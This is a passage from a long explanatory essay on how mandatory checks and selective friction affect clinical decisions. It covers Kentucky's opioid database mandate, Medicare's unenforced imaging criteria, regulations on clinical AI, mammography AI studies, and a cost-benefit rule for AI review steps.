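US states keep databases of the controlled drugs that pharmacies dispense, so doctors can see whether a patient is already getting opioids elsewhere. Kentucky has had one since 1999, but using it was voluntary, and by June 2012 only about a third of eligible prescribers had registered. From July 2012, Kentucky required them to register and to search the database before prescribing most opioids. Within a few months about 95% had registered, and monthly searches rose from under 100,000 to over 350,000.

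*Hassle Costs versus Information* (Alpert, Dykstra and Jacobson, 2022) estimates how Kentucky's mandatory check affected opioid prescribing in emergency departments, where patients can't choose their doctor and the doctor rarely knows their history. It uses insurance claims from 2006 to 2016 to compare Kentucky with 34 states that had no such mandate. Before the mandate, about 26% of visits led to an opioid prescription. The paper estimates that the mandate cut this share by 2.3 percentage points, or almost 9%, after allowing for a decline that was already under way.

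To separate the effect of the information from the effect of the hassle, they compared patients who had filled an opioid prescription in the previous six months with patients who hadn't. For a patient who hadn't, the database contains nothing that should discourage a doctor from prescribing. If prescribing to these patients still falls, it is probably because some doctors would rather not prescribe than log in and search. For patients with recent prescriptions, both the hassle and the information can reduce prescribing, so the extra fall in this group is an estimate of the information's effect.

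Prescribing fell by 1.5 points for patients without recent opioids and by 3.5 points for those with them. In the researchers' full model, the difference between the two groups is 1.9 points. Patients with recent opioids made up 38% of visits, so information accounts for 38% of 1.9, or about 0.7 points of the overall 2.3-point fall. That is 31% of the fall, and the hassle accounts for the other 69%.

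In a footnote, Alpert and colleagues average the results by diagnosis instead and attribute nearly half of the fall in prescribing to information. The 31% is probably the better figure. The footnote averages ratios, and more than half of that average comes from fractures and kidney stones, which are only 6% of visits. Prescribing for these conditions barely fell overall, so dividing the information effect by the fall gives a ratio of 12. Averaging the falls themselves, in percentage points, puts information's share at about 27%.

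The larger doubt is what "hassle" includes, because the term covers any drop in prescribing that the information can't explain. Doctors may also have prescribed less because the mandate reminded them that the state was watching. The researchers expect this effect to be small because the database had existed for years, but most doctors had never registered with it. Also, some patients who looked new to opioids in the insurance claims had bought them with cash. Doctors could see those purchases in the database, but the researchers could not. Cash purchases made up about 8% of the prescriptions in the database.

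Kentucky may also be an unusually strong case. Ukert and Polsky (2023) studied mandates in several states and found that only the broadest ones reduced opioid prescribing after an emergency visit.

### When hassle helps patients

Doctors did not avoid the hassle of the compulsory check equally for every patient. The resulting fall in prescribing may therefore not be a failure, even though doctors were not acting on evidence.

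| Reason for the visit | Share of visits | Prescribed an opioid before the mandate | Fall after the mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opioid usually appropriate (fracture, kidney stone) | 6% | 64% | 0.4 points (not significant) |
| Opioid usually inappropriate (headache, sprain, low back pain) | 14% | 38% | 6.1 points |
| Unclear | 80% | 21% | 2.1 points |

When the check was compulsory, doctors still made the effort to prescribe opioids for broken bones but often didn't for back pain. The check worked as a crude filter because it made them consider whether the prescription was worth a few minutes. Alpert and colleagues conclude that it improved decisions about who got opioids.

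The table supports this less firmly than it seems. Weighted by visits, about two thirds of the fall came from the unclear group, where the researchers could not say whether an opioid was right. They think these conditions are probably closer to the inappropriate ones, which is plausible, but insurance claims do not measure pain. Prescriptions for other painkillers rose by only 0.7 points. The remaining patients may have bought something over the counter or gone home in pain.

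The later outcomes are mildly reassuring. Patients without recent opioids made about 15% fewer emergency visits in the following year. Among those with recent opioids, long-term use fell by 0.7 percentage points from 23%. This drop isn't independent evidence of better health, because it is partly a result of doctors having to search the database at each later visit too.

Hassle is most likely to help when doctors can already tell which patients need the treatment, have been giving it to too many others, and can withhold it fairly safely. Opioids for back pain meet all three conditions. An anticoagulant for the woman with the clot in her lung does not, because a doctor who put off the order to avoid a tiresome form would leave the clot untreated.

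A compulsory review of AI output could have a similar effect. If using the AI's advice means extra work, doctors will use it less, mainly by skipping it where they expect it to help least, and those may not be the cases where the AI is wrong. Doctors in Kentucky decided who got an opioid largely by their own sense of which patients needed one, but a doctor who finds a wrong dose convincing has no such sense to rely on.

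AI can also remove hassle that was useful. Software could search the opioid database and show a summary on the screen, giving doctors the information without the chore. Alpert and colleagues cite an estimate that the searches take a family doctor 13.5 hours a year, but they calculate that removing the hassle entirely would raise prescribing for conditions where opioids are inappropriate by at least 2.8 points. By their figures, that means one more long-term opioid user for roughly every 1,700 patients seen with those conditions. A hospital that automates the search should therefore monitor its prescribing rate afterwards, and may need to add a warning that is better targeted than the chore was.

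### The scan check that Medicare never enforced

In 2014 Congress tried to reduce unnecessary CT, MRI, PET and nuclear medicine scans for patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. CMS's *Appropriate Use Criteria Program*, a page from the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, describes how the check was meant to work:

1. The doctor ordering the scan, or a member of staff acting for them, consults approved decision-support software.
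2. The software reports whether the order meets published criteria, or that no criteria apply to the patient's condition.
3. The provider that performs the scan reports the consultation on its claim for payment.
4. Medicare identifies doctors whose ordering is far out of line, and these doctors then need permission in advance for their scans.

Payment depended on reporting that the consultation had taken place, so the scanning provider could lose its fee if another doctor had skipped the software or failed to pass on the details.

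The law set January 2017 as the start date for consultations, but Medicare had not yet published its list of approved software. Voluntary reporting began in July 2018. In January 2020, Medicare began a testing period in which it paid claims whether or not they included information about the consultation. The agency extended the testing period because of COVID-19, then postponed the penalties, first until at least 2023 and then indefinitely. In its rule for 2024, it paused the programme and withdrew the regulations. CMS's *Appropriate Use Criteria for Advanced Diagnostic Imaging* (2024) gives no date for a restart, and the programme's page still gave none in March 2026.

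The obstacle was that Medicare's payment system could not fully automate sorting claims that needed a consultation from those that did not, according to HFMA's *CY 2024 Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule Summary Part I* (2023), a digest by an association of healthcare finance staff. A single scan might involve two settings, only one of which the law covered. The agency estimated that the requirement would apply to more than 30 million services, not counting some types of claim, so even a modest error rate would have meant refusing to pay for many legitimate scans. Patients could then have faced delays or bills.

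In earlier cost estimates, much of the burden lay outside the check itself. Medicare expected the consultations to cost about $51 million and passing on the orders with the extra information to cost about $94 million. An "automated solution" would have cost $1.85 billion. The estimated effect on Medicare's spending on scans was $700 million. The agency later said that none of these figures was still accurate, because it could not run the programme as the law was written.

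Many doctors were glad to see the programme go. ASNC's *Drop AUC Consultation Information from Medicare Fee-for-Service Claims, CMS Says* describes how the American Society of Nuclear Cardiology led a coalition of medical societies that opposed it as an administrative burden. Others objected to the pause because they thought the criteria would contain costs, or because they had already spent money on software and training. Since Medicare never enforced the check, we can't tell from its history whether it would have reduced unnecessary scans. CMS still encourages doctors to use decision-support software.

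Kentucky's check was easier to enforce than Medicare's, partly because each search took place inside the state's database, so the state could count searches without asking anyone to report them. Medicare needed one clinician to do the check, another provider to report it and a payment system to determine whether the report was required. A legislature that wants doctors to review AI output would do better to rely on records the software already keeps, such as whether the doctor opened the chart, than to require a separate declaration. Those records still won't show whether the doctor thought about what the chart contained.

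### What the rules on clinical AI require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Developers must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

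In 2026 the EU postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission had proposed the later date for AI in regulated products, which include medical devices.

US state legislatures have put duties directly on doctors and insurers. Texas's Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, lets practitioners use AI for diagnosis if they review the records it creates and tell patients they are using it. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids health insurers to let AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issue must make that decision. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually.

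The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software itself. A 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions, and FDA (2026) explains how the agency interprets them:

- The software does not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart tracings.
- It works from medical information such as diagnoses and individual test results.
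- It supports a health professional's judgement and does not replace it.
- The professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations, and so does not rely primarily on the software.

To meet the last condition, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language what data the software needs, how it works and how they validated it. The output should also flag missing or unexpected patient data.

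The FDA considers software for urgent decisions unable to meet this condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The agency adds that automation bias increases when a decision is urgent, which the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues partly supports. The FDA therefore treats urgent tools as medical devices, so the regulator scrutinizes them before they reach a clinician. That makes sense, because a review can't protect patients if clinicians don't have time to do it.

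Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the FDA moved the limit on time-critical software from the third condition to the fourth but still did not define the term. The agency's examples clarify it a little. The FDA will still oversee, as a device, software that predicts a patient's risk of a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours. It does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that predicts longer-term risk from ordinary test results.

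The enoxaparin tool falls between these. It uses a weight, a diagnosis and a blood test, all ordinary medical information. It proposes a single dose, which the FDA would accept if only one option is clinically appropriate. But a clot in the lung needs treatment within hours, and regulators could reasonably disagree about whether that is time-critical. If the tool qualified for the exemption, the advice about unexpected data might lead its developer to show the date of the kidney result, though the guidance doesn't specifically mention old results.

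### What the rules leave to hospitals

| Rule | Who has the duty | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers and the organisations using the system | Trained people who can override or stop the system | Whether anyone reviews each output |
| FDA guidance | Developers who want the exemption | A basis that a clinician could review | Whether the clinician reviews it |
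| Texas SB 1188 | Practitioners | Review of the records that AI creates | How closely they read |
| California SB 1120 | Health insurers | A competent professional decides on denials | How long they spend |

None of these rules requires a timed pause, a typed reason or a box confirming "I have reviewed this output". Hospitals that add such steps do so by choice, usually to have evidence if a regulator or court asks for it. In Texas, a confirmation box may be a convenient way to document compliance, but the law requires reviewing the record itself. The FDA's guidance gives hospitals even less reason to add a box, because it is addressed to developers and is not binding even on them.

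The rules also call for little evidence that the review works. The FDA says developers may need to test usability "in some cases". California requires insurers to review the performance of their AI tools periodically, but not to test the professionals who sign the denials. The EU's article requires effective oversight, but it doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch or require a trial with planted errors. A developer could make overseers aware of automation bias with a paragraph in the manual. Even after 20 hours of training in judging AI output, the Pakistani doctors scored lower when they were given flawed recommendations.

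These gaps matter most for the FDA's exemption. The agency exempts software on the grounds that a clinician can check it, so the clinician's check replaces the regulator's. But clinicians who are able to check can still miss errors. Doctors missed two thirds of faulty AI-drafted messages, though they could, in principle, have reviewed every one.

### Should the law fix the check?

The best argument for legal duties is that people skip voluntary checks to save time and money. Kentucky's database was free to use for 13 years, and most prescribers never signed up. The same is likely to happen with reviews of AI drafts. A clinic that lets doctors sign drafts unread can see more patients than one that requires reading, and a product that needs less checking is easier to sell. A law that binds every clinic removes the advantage of skipping the check.

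Insurers save money when they deny care, and software can deny requests much faster than people can. California's law requires a human decision for denials but not for approvals, so it slows only the decisions where the insurer's interest conflicts with the patient's. It also gives patients who are refused treatment a professional to question, though the answer will be of little use if that professional signs hundreds of denials an hour.

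The argument against writing a check into law is that mistakes in its details become hard to correct. Congress required reports on the scan check to be submitted with claims for payment. When this proved unworkable, some commenters suggested that the software companies should do the reporting, and others wanted Medicare to move the check into its existing quality programmes. The agency replied that both would need a change in the law. By then the check had still not been enforced, and the agency believed that the quality programmes had already met many of its original goals.

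AI makes this problem worse because it changes faster than statutes. A duty to review every AI-created record may be reasonable while one record in twenty contains an error. If later systems make an error in only one record in 2,000, doctors will still be legally required to read every record. Legislators can reduce the risk by specifying in the statute who is responsible and what the check must achieve, leaving the method to rules that an agency can amend, and having the duty expire unless someone shows that it works.

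In 2013, a year after the mandate, Kentucky's legislature passed a second law to address complaints about the first, with further exemptions from the search. An official evaluation in 2015 also looked for unintended effects, including whether the hassle was discouraging doctors from prescribing opioids to patients who needed them.

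## Which cases should be slowed?

Kentucky later added exemptions to try to keep a check for the patients who needed it and drop it for the rest. A hospital that adds friction to AI output has to make the same choice. It should slow a case when a mistake would do serious or lasting harm and a specific sign suggests the output may be wrong. Where possible, that sign should come from outside the AI, such as a newer blood test or a clinician's different answer, because an AI system can be wrong without flagging any uncertainty.

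### Signs that a case needs more time

The table applies the usual criteria to the order for 80 mg of enoxaparin twice a day.

| Criterion | Would it slow this order? |
|---|---|
| Severe or irreversible harm | Yes. An overdose can cause serious bleeding, and doctors can only partly reverse the drug |
| The AI's uncertainty | No. The tool used a clearance of 53, well above the threshold of 30 |
| Disagreement between doctor and AI | Only if the doctor works out a dose from this morning's result |
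| Unfamiliar patient | Probably not. A 78-year-old of ordinary weight with a clot is a typical case |
| Time pressure | Unclear. A rushed doctor is more likely to miss the error, but the clot needs treatment soon |

Severity is the only criterion that reliably picks out her order, but it would also pick out every other treatment dose of an anticoagulant, and nearly all of those are correct. Using uncertainty alone would slow many orders where a mistake hardly matters. A hospital can combine the two by estimating how much harm a minute of checking prevents. The values below are invented and assume a three-minute check that catches 80% of errors.

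| Order | Chance it is wrong | Harm if wrong | Harm prevented per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enoxaparin, kidney function has halved | 30% | 10 | 0.8 |
| Enoxaparin, kidney function is stable | 1% | 10 | 0.027 |
| Skin cream, AI is unsure | 30% | 0.1 | 0.008 |

A minute spent on the top order does 30 times as much good as a minute on the same drug for a stable patient, and 100 times as much as a minute on the cream.

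An AI's errors can be concentrated in the cases where it and the doctor disagree. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the AI is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in 26% of cases, and those cases will contain 80% of the AI's errors. Mistakes are often related, however, and in the Madrid consultations, selecting cases by disagreement would have reached only about 60% of the AI's errors.

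The clearest warning in the enoxaparin case is that the chart contains a newer kidney result than the one the tool used. The software could recalculate the dose with the newest result and slow the order only if the dose changes. This would be better than slowing every order after a large change in kidney function, because a fall in clearance from 90 to 60 doesn't affect the dose, but a fall from 32 to 29 does.

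### Urgent and dangerous at once

The criteria conflict most when a patient urgently needs a risky treatment. Sometimes the hospital can separate the urgent part of the decision from the risky part. For example, the first enoxaparin injection is the same on either dosing schedule, so only the second has to wait for a pharmacist's check.

Other decisions can't be divided. If her clot were large enough to cause her blood pressure to collapse, her doctors might consider a drug that dissolves clots. The drug can cause bleeding in the brain and can't be taken back once given, but a delay of even minutes matters. In such cases, checks should run alongside the work so they don't delay it. While a nurse prepares the drug, the software can search the chart for recent surgery or a previous stroke, and a colleague can read the results aloud.

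Time pressure also affects clinicians. The pathologists in Rosbach's experiment made larger errors when they were rushed, so a hospital that switches off its checks on busy nights would remove them when doctors most need them. But busy doctors are more likely to click through whatever prompt appears. On those nights, the extra work should go to software or to someone with a shorter queue.

Slowing the cases of unfamiliar patients can also make care less equal. An AI system has the least training data on rare groups, which may include ethnic minorities and people with unusual diseases. If the hospital slows all of their cases, they will wait longer than other patients, and some of them already get worse care. The extra check has to be quick and provide new information, or it will only add to their disadvantage.

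### A second look at mammograms

The largest test of selective friction comes from breast screening in Germany. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the PRAIM study, which covered 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. In the German programme, two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms. If either finds something suspicious, a group of radiologists discusses the case and decides whether to recall the woman for tests.

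The AI software had a "safety net" feature. The radiologist read the mammograms without seeing any suspicious areas marked. If the radiologist called them normal but the AI had rated them highly suspicious, an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist could accept or reject the suggestion. For 260,739 women, at least one radiologist used the software.

| What happened | Examinations | Share of all AI-supported examinations |
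|---|---|---|
| AI rated the examination highly suspicious | 3,959 | 1.5% |
| Prompt appeared | 2,233 | 0.9% |
| Radiologist accepted the prompt | 1,077 | 0.4% |
| Woman recalled for tests | 541 | 0.2% |
| Cancer diagnosed | 204 | 0.08% |

Radiologists accepted 48% of the prompts, and one prompt in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. Of the women recalled after an accepted prompt, 38% had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all women recalled in the AI group.

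The prompts added little reading time. The median reading time was 99 seconds for safety-net examinations and 30 seconds for those where the AI had made no confident prediction. If each prompt added about 69 seconds, the 2,233 prompts took around 43 hours in total, or 13 minutes for each cancer. This estimate excludes the group discussions and the tests on women who turned out to be healthy. The New York identity box, which appeared at every ordering session, took 1.5 hours for each wrong-patient order it prevented.

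The prompt probably worked well because it came after the radiologist had formed an opinion, appeared in fewer than 1% of examinations, and pointed to a spot the radiologist could check quickly. Many other prompts in medicine have none of these advantages.

The count of 204 cancers may overstate the benefit. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed them, but the other radiologist might have flagged some. Sixty-one were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer that may never become dangerous, so some women may have had treatment they did not need. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected prompts were right. The researchers plan to use two to three years of follow-up to find out.

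PRAIM was also an observational study. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each examination, and some preferred it for examinations that the AI had tagged as normal and used their old software for the rest, possibly because the AI software at first could not enlarge all four images together. This left more cancers in the comparison group. Before statistical adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without. After adjustment, they were 6.7 and 5.7, a difference of 1.0 (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 1.7). The result depends heavily on the adjustment, which more than doubled the difference, but it held up in several alternative analyses.

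The software also made some readings faster. It tagged 59% of the AI group's examinations as normal, and the median reading of these took 16 seconds. Radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations with this tag. In the comparison group, where they did not see the tags, they found 25 among the 107,164 examinations that the AI had classed as normal. At that rate, they would have found about 36 in the AI group, so the tag may have led them to miss around 16. The numbers are small, and the radiologists' choice of software could explain the difference, but the result is consistent with omission errors. Slowing some cases also implies that the others are safe, so an evaluation of the filter should include any errors caused by that reassurance.

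### One reader or two

The Swedish MASAI trial used AI to decide which mammograms two radiologists should read instead of one. The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination.

The trial mainly tested whether the lighter checking let more cancers through. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening. Among nearly 106,000 women, the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the top of the interval, an 18% increase, was just under that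 limit. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

Because MASAI was randomised, it is much stronger evidence than PRAIM that a hospital can safely reduce checking for low-risk cases. It doesn't show how much of the benefit came from selection, because the software also helped radiologists spot cancers. The low-risk cases still had a human reader, so the trial doesn't support leaving them unread.

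A single risk score works in breast screening because every missed cancer is roughly the same kind of harm. For prescribing, the score would also have to account for the harm each drug can cause.

Hospitals can't simply copy another site's threshold. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial run of Google's mammography AI on 9,266 cases at 12 British sites. The live data differed from the data used to set the thresholds, so the researchers had to recalibrate them. A threshold meant to slow 1% of cases at one hospital could slow 5% or almost none at another.

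### What doctors make of silence

With selective prediction, a hospital withholds AI output that is likely to be wrong instead of slowing the clinician. Developers have usually evaluated this method by assuming that clinicians who get no prediction will decide as if the AI did not exist. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 American hospital clinicians.

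The clinicians read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to give the standard treatment for each of three conditions: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Such patients may have any combination of these, or none. Everyone completed three cases without AI, then six with it. Half of those six included at least one prediction that the researchers had marked as potentially harmful. One randomly chosen group saw all the predictions. For the other group, the software replaced the marked ones with the message "the model defers to you". The results below cover only the marked predictions.

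| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patient did not need the treatment but got it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Patient needed the treatment but did not get it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions removed almost all of the extra unnecessary treatment but none of the extra missed treatment. Clinicians seem to have taken a missing prediction as a "no". If the AI named heart failure and deferred on pneumonia, they were less likely to give antibiotics to a patient who needed them, even though they had ticked a box confirming that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the conditions on the screen may have come to mind more easily than the missing one.

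Missed treatment increased by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had. People may learn with experience how to interpret the tool's silence, but the experienced group also included more physicians, and the study was too small for a formal comparison. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may also have contributed to the gap between the outer columns of the table.

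The researchers used the correct answers to decide which predictions to hide. They hid every wrong prediction, plus a few correct ones to make the filter imperfect. A real system wouldn't have the answers, so it would hide more correct predictions and show some wrong ones. These results therefore probably overstate how well the method would work in practice.

In the enoxaparin example, a clinician could take an empty dose box to mean that the patient needs no anticoagulant, and that mistake might be more dangerous than the overdose. The screen should show why the box is empty and what still needs to be done, for example: "No dose proposed because the kidney result is two days old. This patient still needs treatment." Nobody seems to have tested whether such a message prevents this mistake.

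### Who is better at the task?

The value of slowing a case also depends on whether the clinician can improve on the AI's answer. Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu build a framework on this idea in *Trust, Scrutiny, or Collaboration?* (2026), published in NEJM AI. They propose that the amount of scrutiny should depend on how well the AI and the clinician each perform on the task. A hospital could apply the principle like this:

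| Performance on the task | Where to put the friction |
|---|---|
| Clinician clearly better | Before the clinician sees the AI output, or hide it |
| AI clearly better | Before the clinician departs from the AI's answer, with random checks on the AI |
| Similar, with different mistakes | On cases where the two disagree |

A simulation offers some support for this. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) used emergency department records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee and a hospital in Boston. One AI model predicted at triage which patients would die or need intensive care, and another predicted which would return within 30 days of discharge. A separate "auditor" model hid the predictions it estimated were likely to be wrong or uncertain.

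The scores below measure how well each arrangement separated patients who had the outcome from those who did not. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The last column gives the range for three versions of the auditor.

| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | All predictions shown | Doubtful predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Vanderbilt | 0.772 | 0.868 | 0.796 | 0.773–0.784 |
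| Triage, Boston | 0.804 | 0.881 | 0.837 | 0.806–0.811 |
| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.905–0.914 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.927 | 0.829 | 0.821 | 0.885–0.917 |

Hiding the AI's predictions lost most of the benefit at triage, where the AI was better than the doctors, but hiding the doubtful ones prevented most or all of the harm at discharge, where the doctors were better. In Boston, though, the doctors did best without AI, an option that a hospital could easily overlook when choosing between filters.

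The doctors' own decisions came from the records, but their responses to the AI were simulated. In the simulation, they always accepted a warning about an elderly or very ill patient, accepted one in five other warnings, and never accepted advice that a patient was less ill than they thought. Hidden predictions were assumed to have no effect on them, which Jabbour's experiment gives reason to doubt. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians who see only some predictions may start to ignore them, or may trust them too much because the predictions have passed a filter. That trust would become dangerous if the patient population changed and nobody updated the auditor.

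Brown and colleagues also examined whether suppression is fair to different groups of patients. An auditor could learn that the AI is poor at assessing one group and hide most of its predictions for them, leaving that group without the benefits of AI. This did not happen in their experiments. The auditor that used the AI's uncertainty was often the fairest of the three, perhaps because high uncertainty can indicate that a patient is unlike those in the training data.

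Friction can also vary with the skill of the individual user. Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, tried this outside medicine with 100 people who answered 60 multiple-choice questions on four subjects. They could press a button to see a language model's answer. People in one group first took a short quiz, and if they beat the model's average on a subject, an extra screen told them so and asked whether they really wanted to see its answer. (The paper's formula has this condition the wrong way round, but the text is clear.)

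The extra screen made people consult the model less, with no significant change in their accuracy. They also consulted it less on biology, where nobody had done well enough on the quiz to see the screen. Their estimates of the model's accuracy had fallen for every subject. If doctors react the same way, slowing an AI tool where it is weak may also put them off using it where it is strong.

The quiz had only five questions per subject, which is too few to measure skill. Someone who answers 60% of questions correctly would get at least four out of five right about a third of the time. A hospital that rated each doctor on a handful of cases would often slow the wrong doctors.

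Even with a good measure, it isn't obvious who needs the friction. Collins and colleagues slowed the strongest users because they had the least to gain from the model. But in Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment, wrong suggestions most easily misled the least experienced radiologists. An expert may need a reason to wait before looking at the AI output, while a trainee needs a check before acting on it.

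The framework by Zwaan and colleagues has a similar difficulty, because performance on a task is an average over many patients. Hospitals should therefore measure performance separately for the kinds of case where the AI lacks information the clinician has, such as this morning's blood test results. A new tool has no such measurements, which is a reason to start with full review and reduce it gradually, as Utah plans to do with prescription renewals.

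### Confident errors

The main objection to selective friction is that a filter based on the AI's own uncertainty lets through the errors the AI makes confidently, which may also be the most persuasive. In the enoxaparin proposal, for example, the tool calculated correctly but used an old number. The graded warnings in Kenya have the same weakness, because many visits that ended green still contained treatment errors.

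Data from breast screening indicate the size of the problem. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* is a retrospective study of how the software used in MASAI scored mammograms from women who later had an interval cancer. Only 45.0% received the top score of 10. Under MASAI's rules, the other 55% would have had one reader instead of two. A second reader could not have found all of these cancers, because some were probably too small to see. A newer version of the software gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had already found at screening, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers, at 44.5%.

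Signals independent of the AI's confidence, such as a dose recalculated with the newest blood test, can catch some of these errors. But no list of signals covers faults nobody has thought of, so a random sample of the cases that pass the filter still needs to be checked.

Suppose an AI tool proposes 10,000 doses a month, and the filter slows 500 of them, of which 100 are wrong. A pharmacist also checks a random 2% of the other 9,500, or 190 a month, and finds 11 wrong doses in a year. That suggests about 46 wrong doses a month get past the filter, so the filter catches roughly 68% of all errors. With so few errors in the sample, the true share could be from about 55% to 81%. Without the random checks, the hospital would know about the 100 errors in the slowed cases and could easily believe there were no others.

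The checks can be random but more frequent for riskier drugs. Of the orders that weren't slowed, the pharmacist might look at 10% of those for anticoagulants, insulin and opioids, and 0.5% of those for skin creams.

Random checks are much more useful for measuring how well a filter works than for protecting patients. In this example, they stop about one of the 46 wrong doses that get past the filter each month. For drugs that can kill, the hospital also needs a fixed rule that compares every dose with the latest laboratory results. Software can run that comparison on all 10,000 proposals and interrupt a doctor only when the dose conflicts with the results.

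## How can a hospital tell a protective step from a wasteful one?

Even a rule that interrupts doctors only when a dose conflicts with the laboratory results takes some of their time and will sometimes delay a good order. A hospital should keep such a step if it prevents more harm than it causes, counting lost clinician time as a harm. Override rates and click counts are easy to collect but are not enough to determine this. Most of the numbers needed take a few months of deliberate measurement.

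### The decision rule

For each AI proposal that the step applies to:

Net benefit = (*p* × *e* × *H*) − *T* − (1 − *p*) × *r* × *D* − *A*

- *p* is the chance that the AI proposal is wrong.
- *e* is the gain in catch rate, compared with doing without the step.
- *H* is the harm avoided by catching one wrong proposal.
- *T* is the cost of the clinician's time.
- *r* is the share of good proposals that clinicians delay or reject because of the step, and *D* is the average harm when they do.
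- *A* is the harm from other warnings that clinicians miss because the step has used up some of their attention.

The step is protective if the result is positive and bureaucratic if it is negative. Every term has to be in the same unit. A convenient unit is the average harm done by a wrong proposal that nobody catches, which makes *H* equal to 1. The hospital then has to judge, in that unit, how much harm losing a good proposal does and how much good an hour of a pharmacist's time would do elsewhere. These judgements are uncomfortable, but a hospital that adds a step without making them is still choosing to use pharmacists' time on it.

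### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. An AI tool proposes 10,000 dose changes a month, and 2% of them are wrong. A 20-second check raises the share of errors that clinicians catch from 40% to 60%, but also makes them reject 0.5% of the correct changes. The hospital could apply the check to every proposal or only to the riskiest 1,000, which contain half the errors.

For the last row of the table, suppose that losing a good change does a quarter as much harm as an uncaught error, and that an hour of clinicians' time spent elsewhere would prevent a fifth as much harm as an uncaught error does. This calculation leaves out attention for now.

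| | All 10,000 | Riskiest 1,000 | Other 9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Extra errors caught | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Clinicians' time | 56 hours | 5.6 hours | 50 hours |
| Good changes lost | 49 | 4.5 | 44.5 |
| Net benefit, in uncaught errors | +16.6 | +17.8 | −1.1 |

Checking all 10,000 proposals passes the test because the net benefit is well above zero, but the whole benefit comes from the riskiest 1,000. In the other 9,000, clinicians spend two and a half hours and lose more than two good changes for each extra error they catch. A hospital that evaluated only the full check would conclude that it works and would keep spending 50 hours a month on checks with no net benefit.

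The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Net benefit, all 10,000 | Net benefit, riskiest 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | +17 | +18 |
| A lost good change is as harmful as an error | −20 | +14 |
| A lost good change does no harm | +29 | +19 |
| The catch rate rises only to 45% | −13 | +3 |
| The riskiest 1,000 contain a tenth of the errors | +17 | +2 |
| The AI is wrong 0.2% of the time | −20 | −0.3 |

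Checking everything becomes the better choice if lost changes do no harm, perhaps because someone always restores them within the hour, or if the risk score is poor at finding errors. If clinicians start clicking through the check, so that the catch rate rises only to 45%, the full check does more harm than good and the selective one has barely any net benefit. If the AI becomes ten times more accurate, neither check is worth having.

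The demand on clinicians' attention could also reverse the conclusion. If the 10,000 prompts made clinicians miss 17 comparable errors elsewhere, about one for every 600 prompts, the full check would have no net benefit. The selective check would still have a net benefit unless it caused at least one miss for every 56 prompts.

A small share of alerts may provide most of the benefit. In *An empirical model to estimate the potential impact of medication safety alerts*, Weingart, Simchowitz and Padolsky (2009) analysed more than 270,000 prescriptions from an outpatient prescribing system. Using an expert panel's estimates, they calculated that it took 331 alerts to prevent one drug injury, and that 10% of the alerts probably accounted for 60% of the injuries prevented. At those rates, the most useful tenth prevented one injury per 55 alerts, and the rest prevented one per 745. These figures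 come from the panel's opinions of what would have happened, not from counted injuries, and the estimates varied widely. The median estimate was 39 fewer hospital admissions, with half of the estimates between 14 and 100.

### Does the step catch errors?

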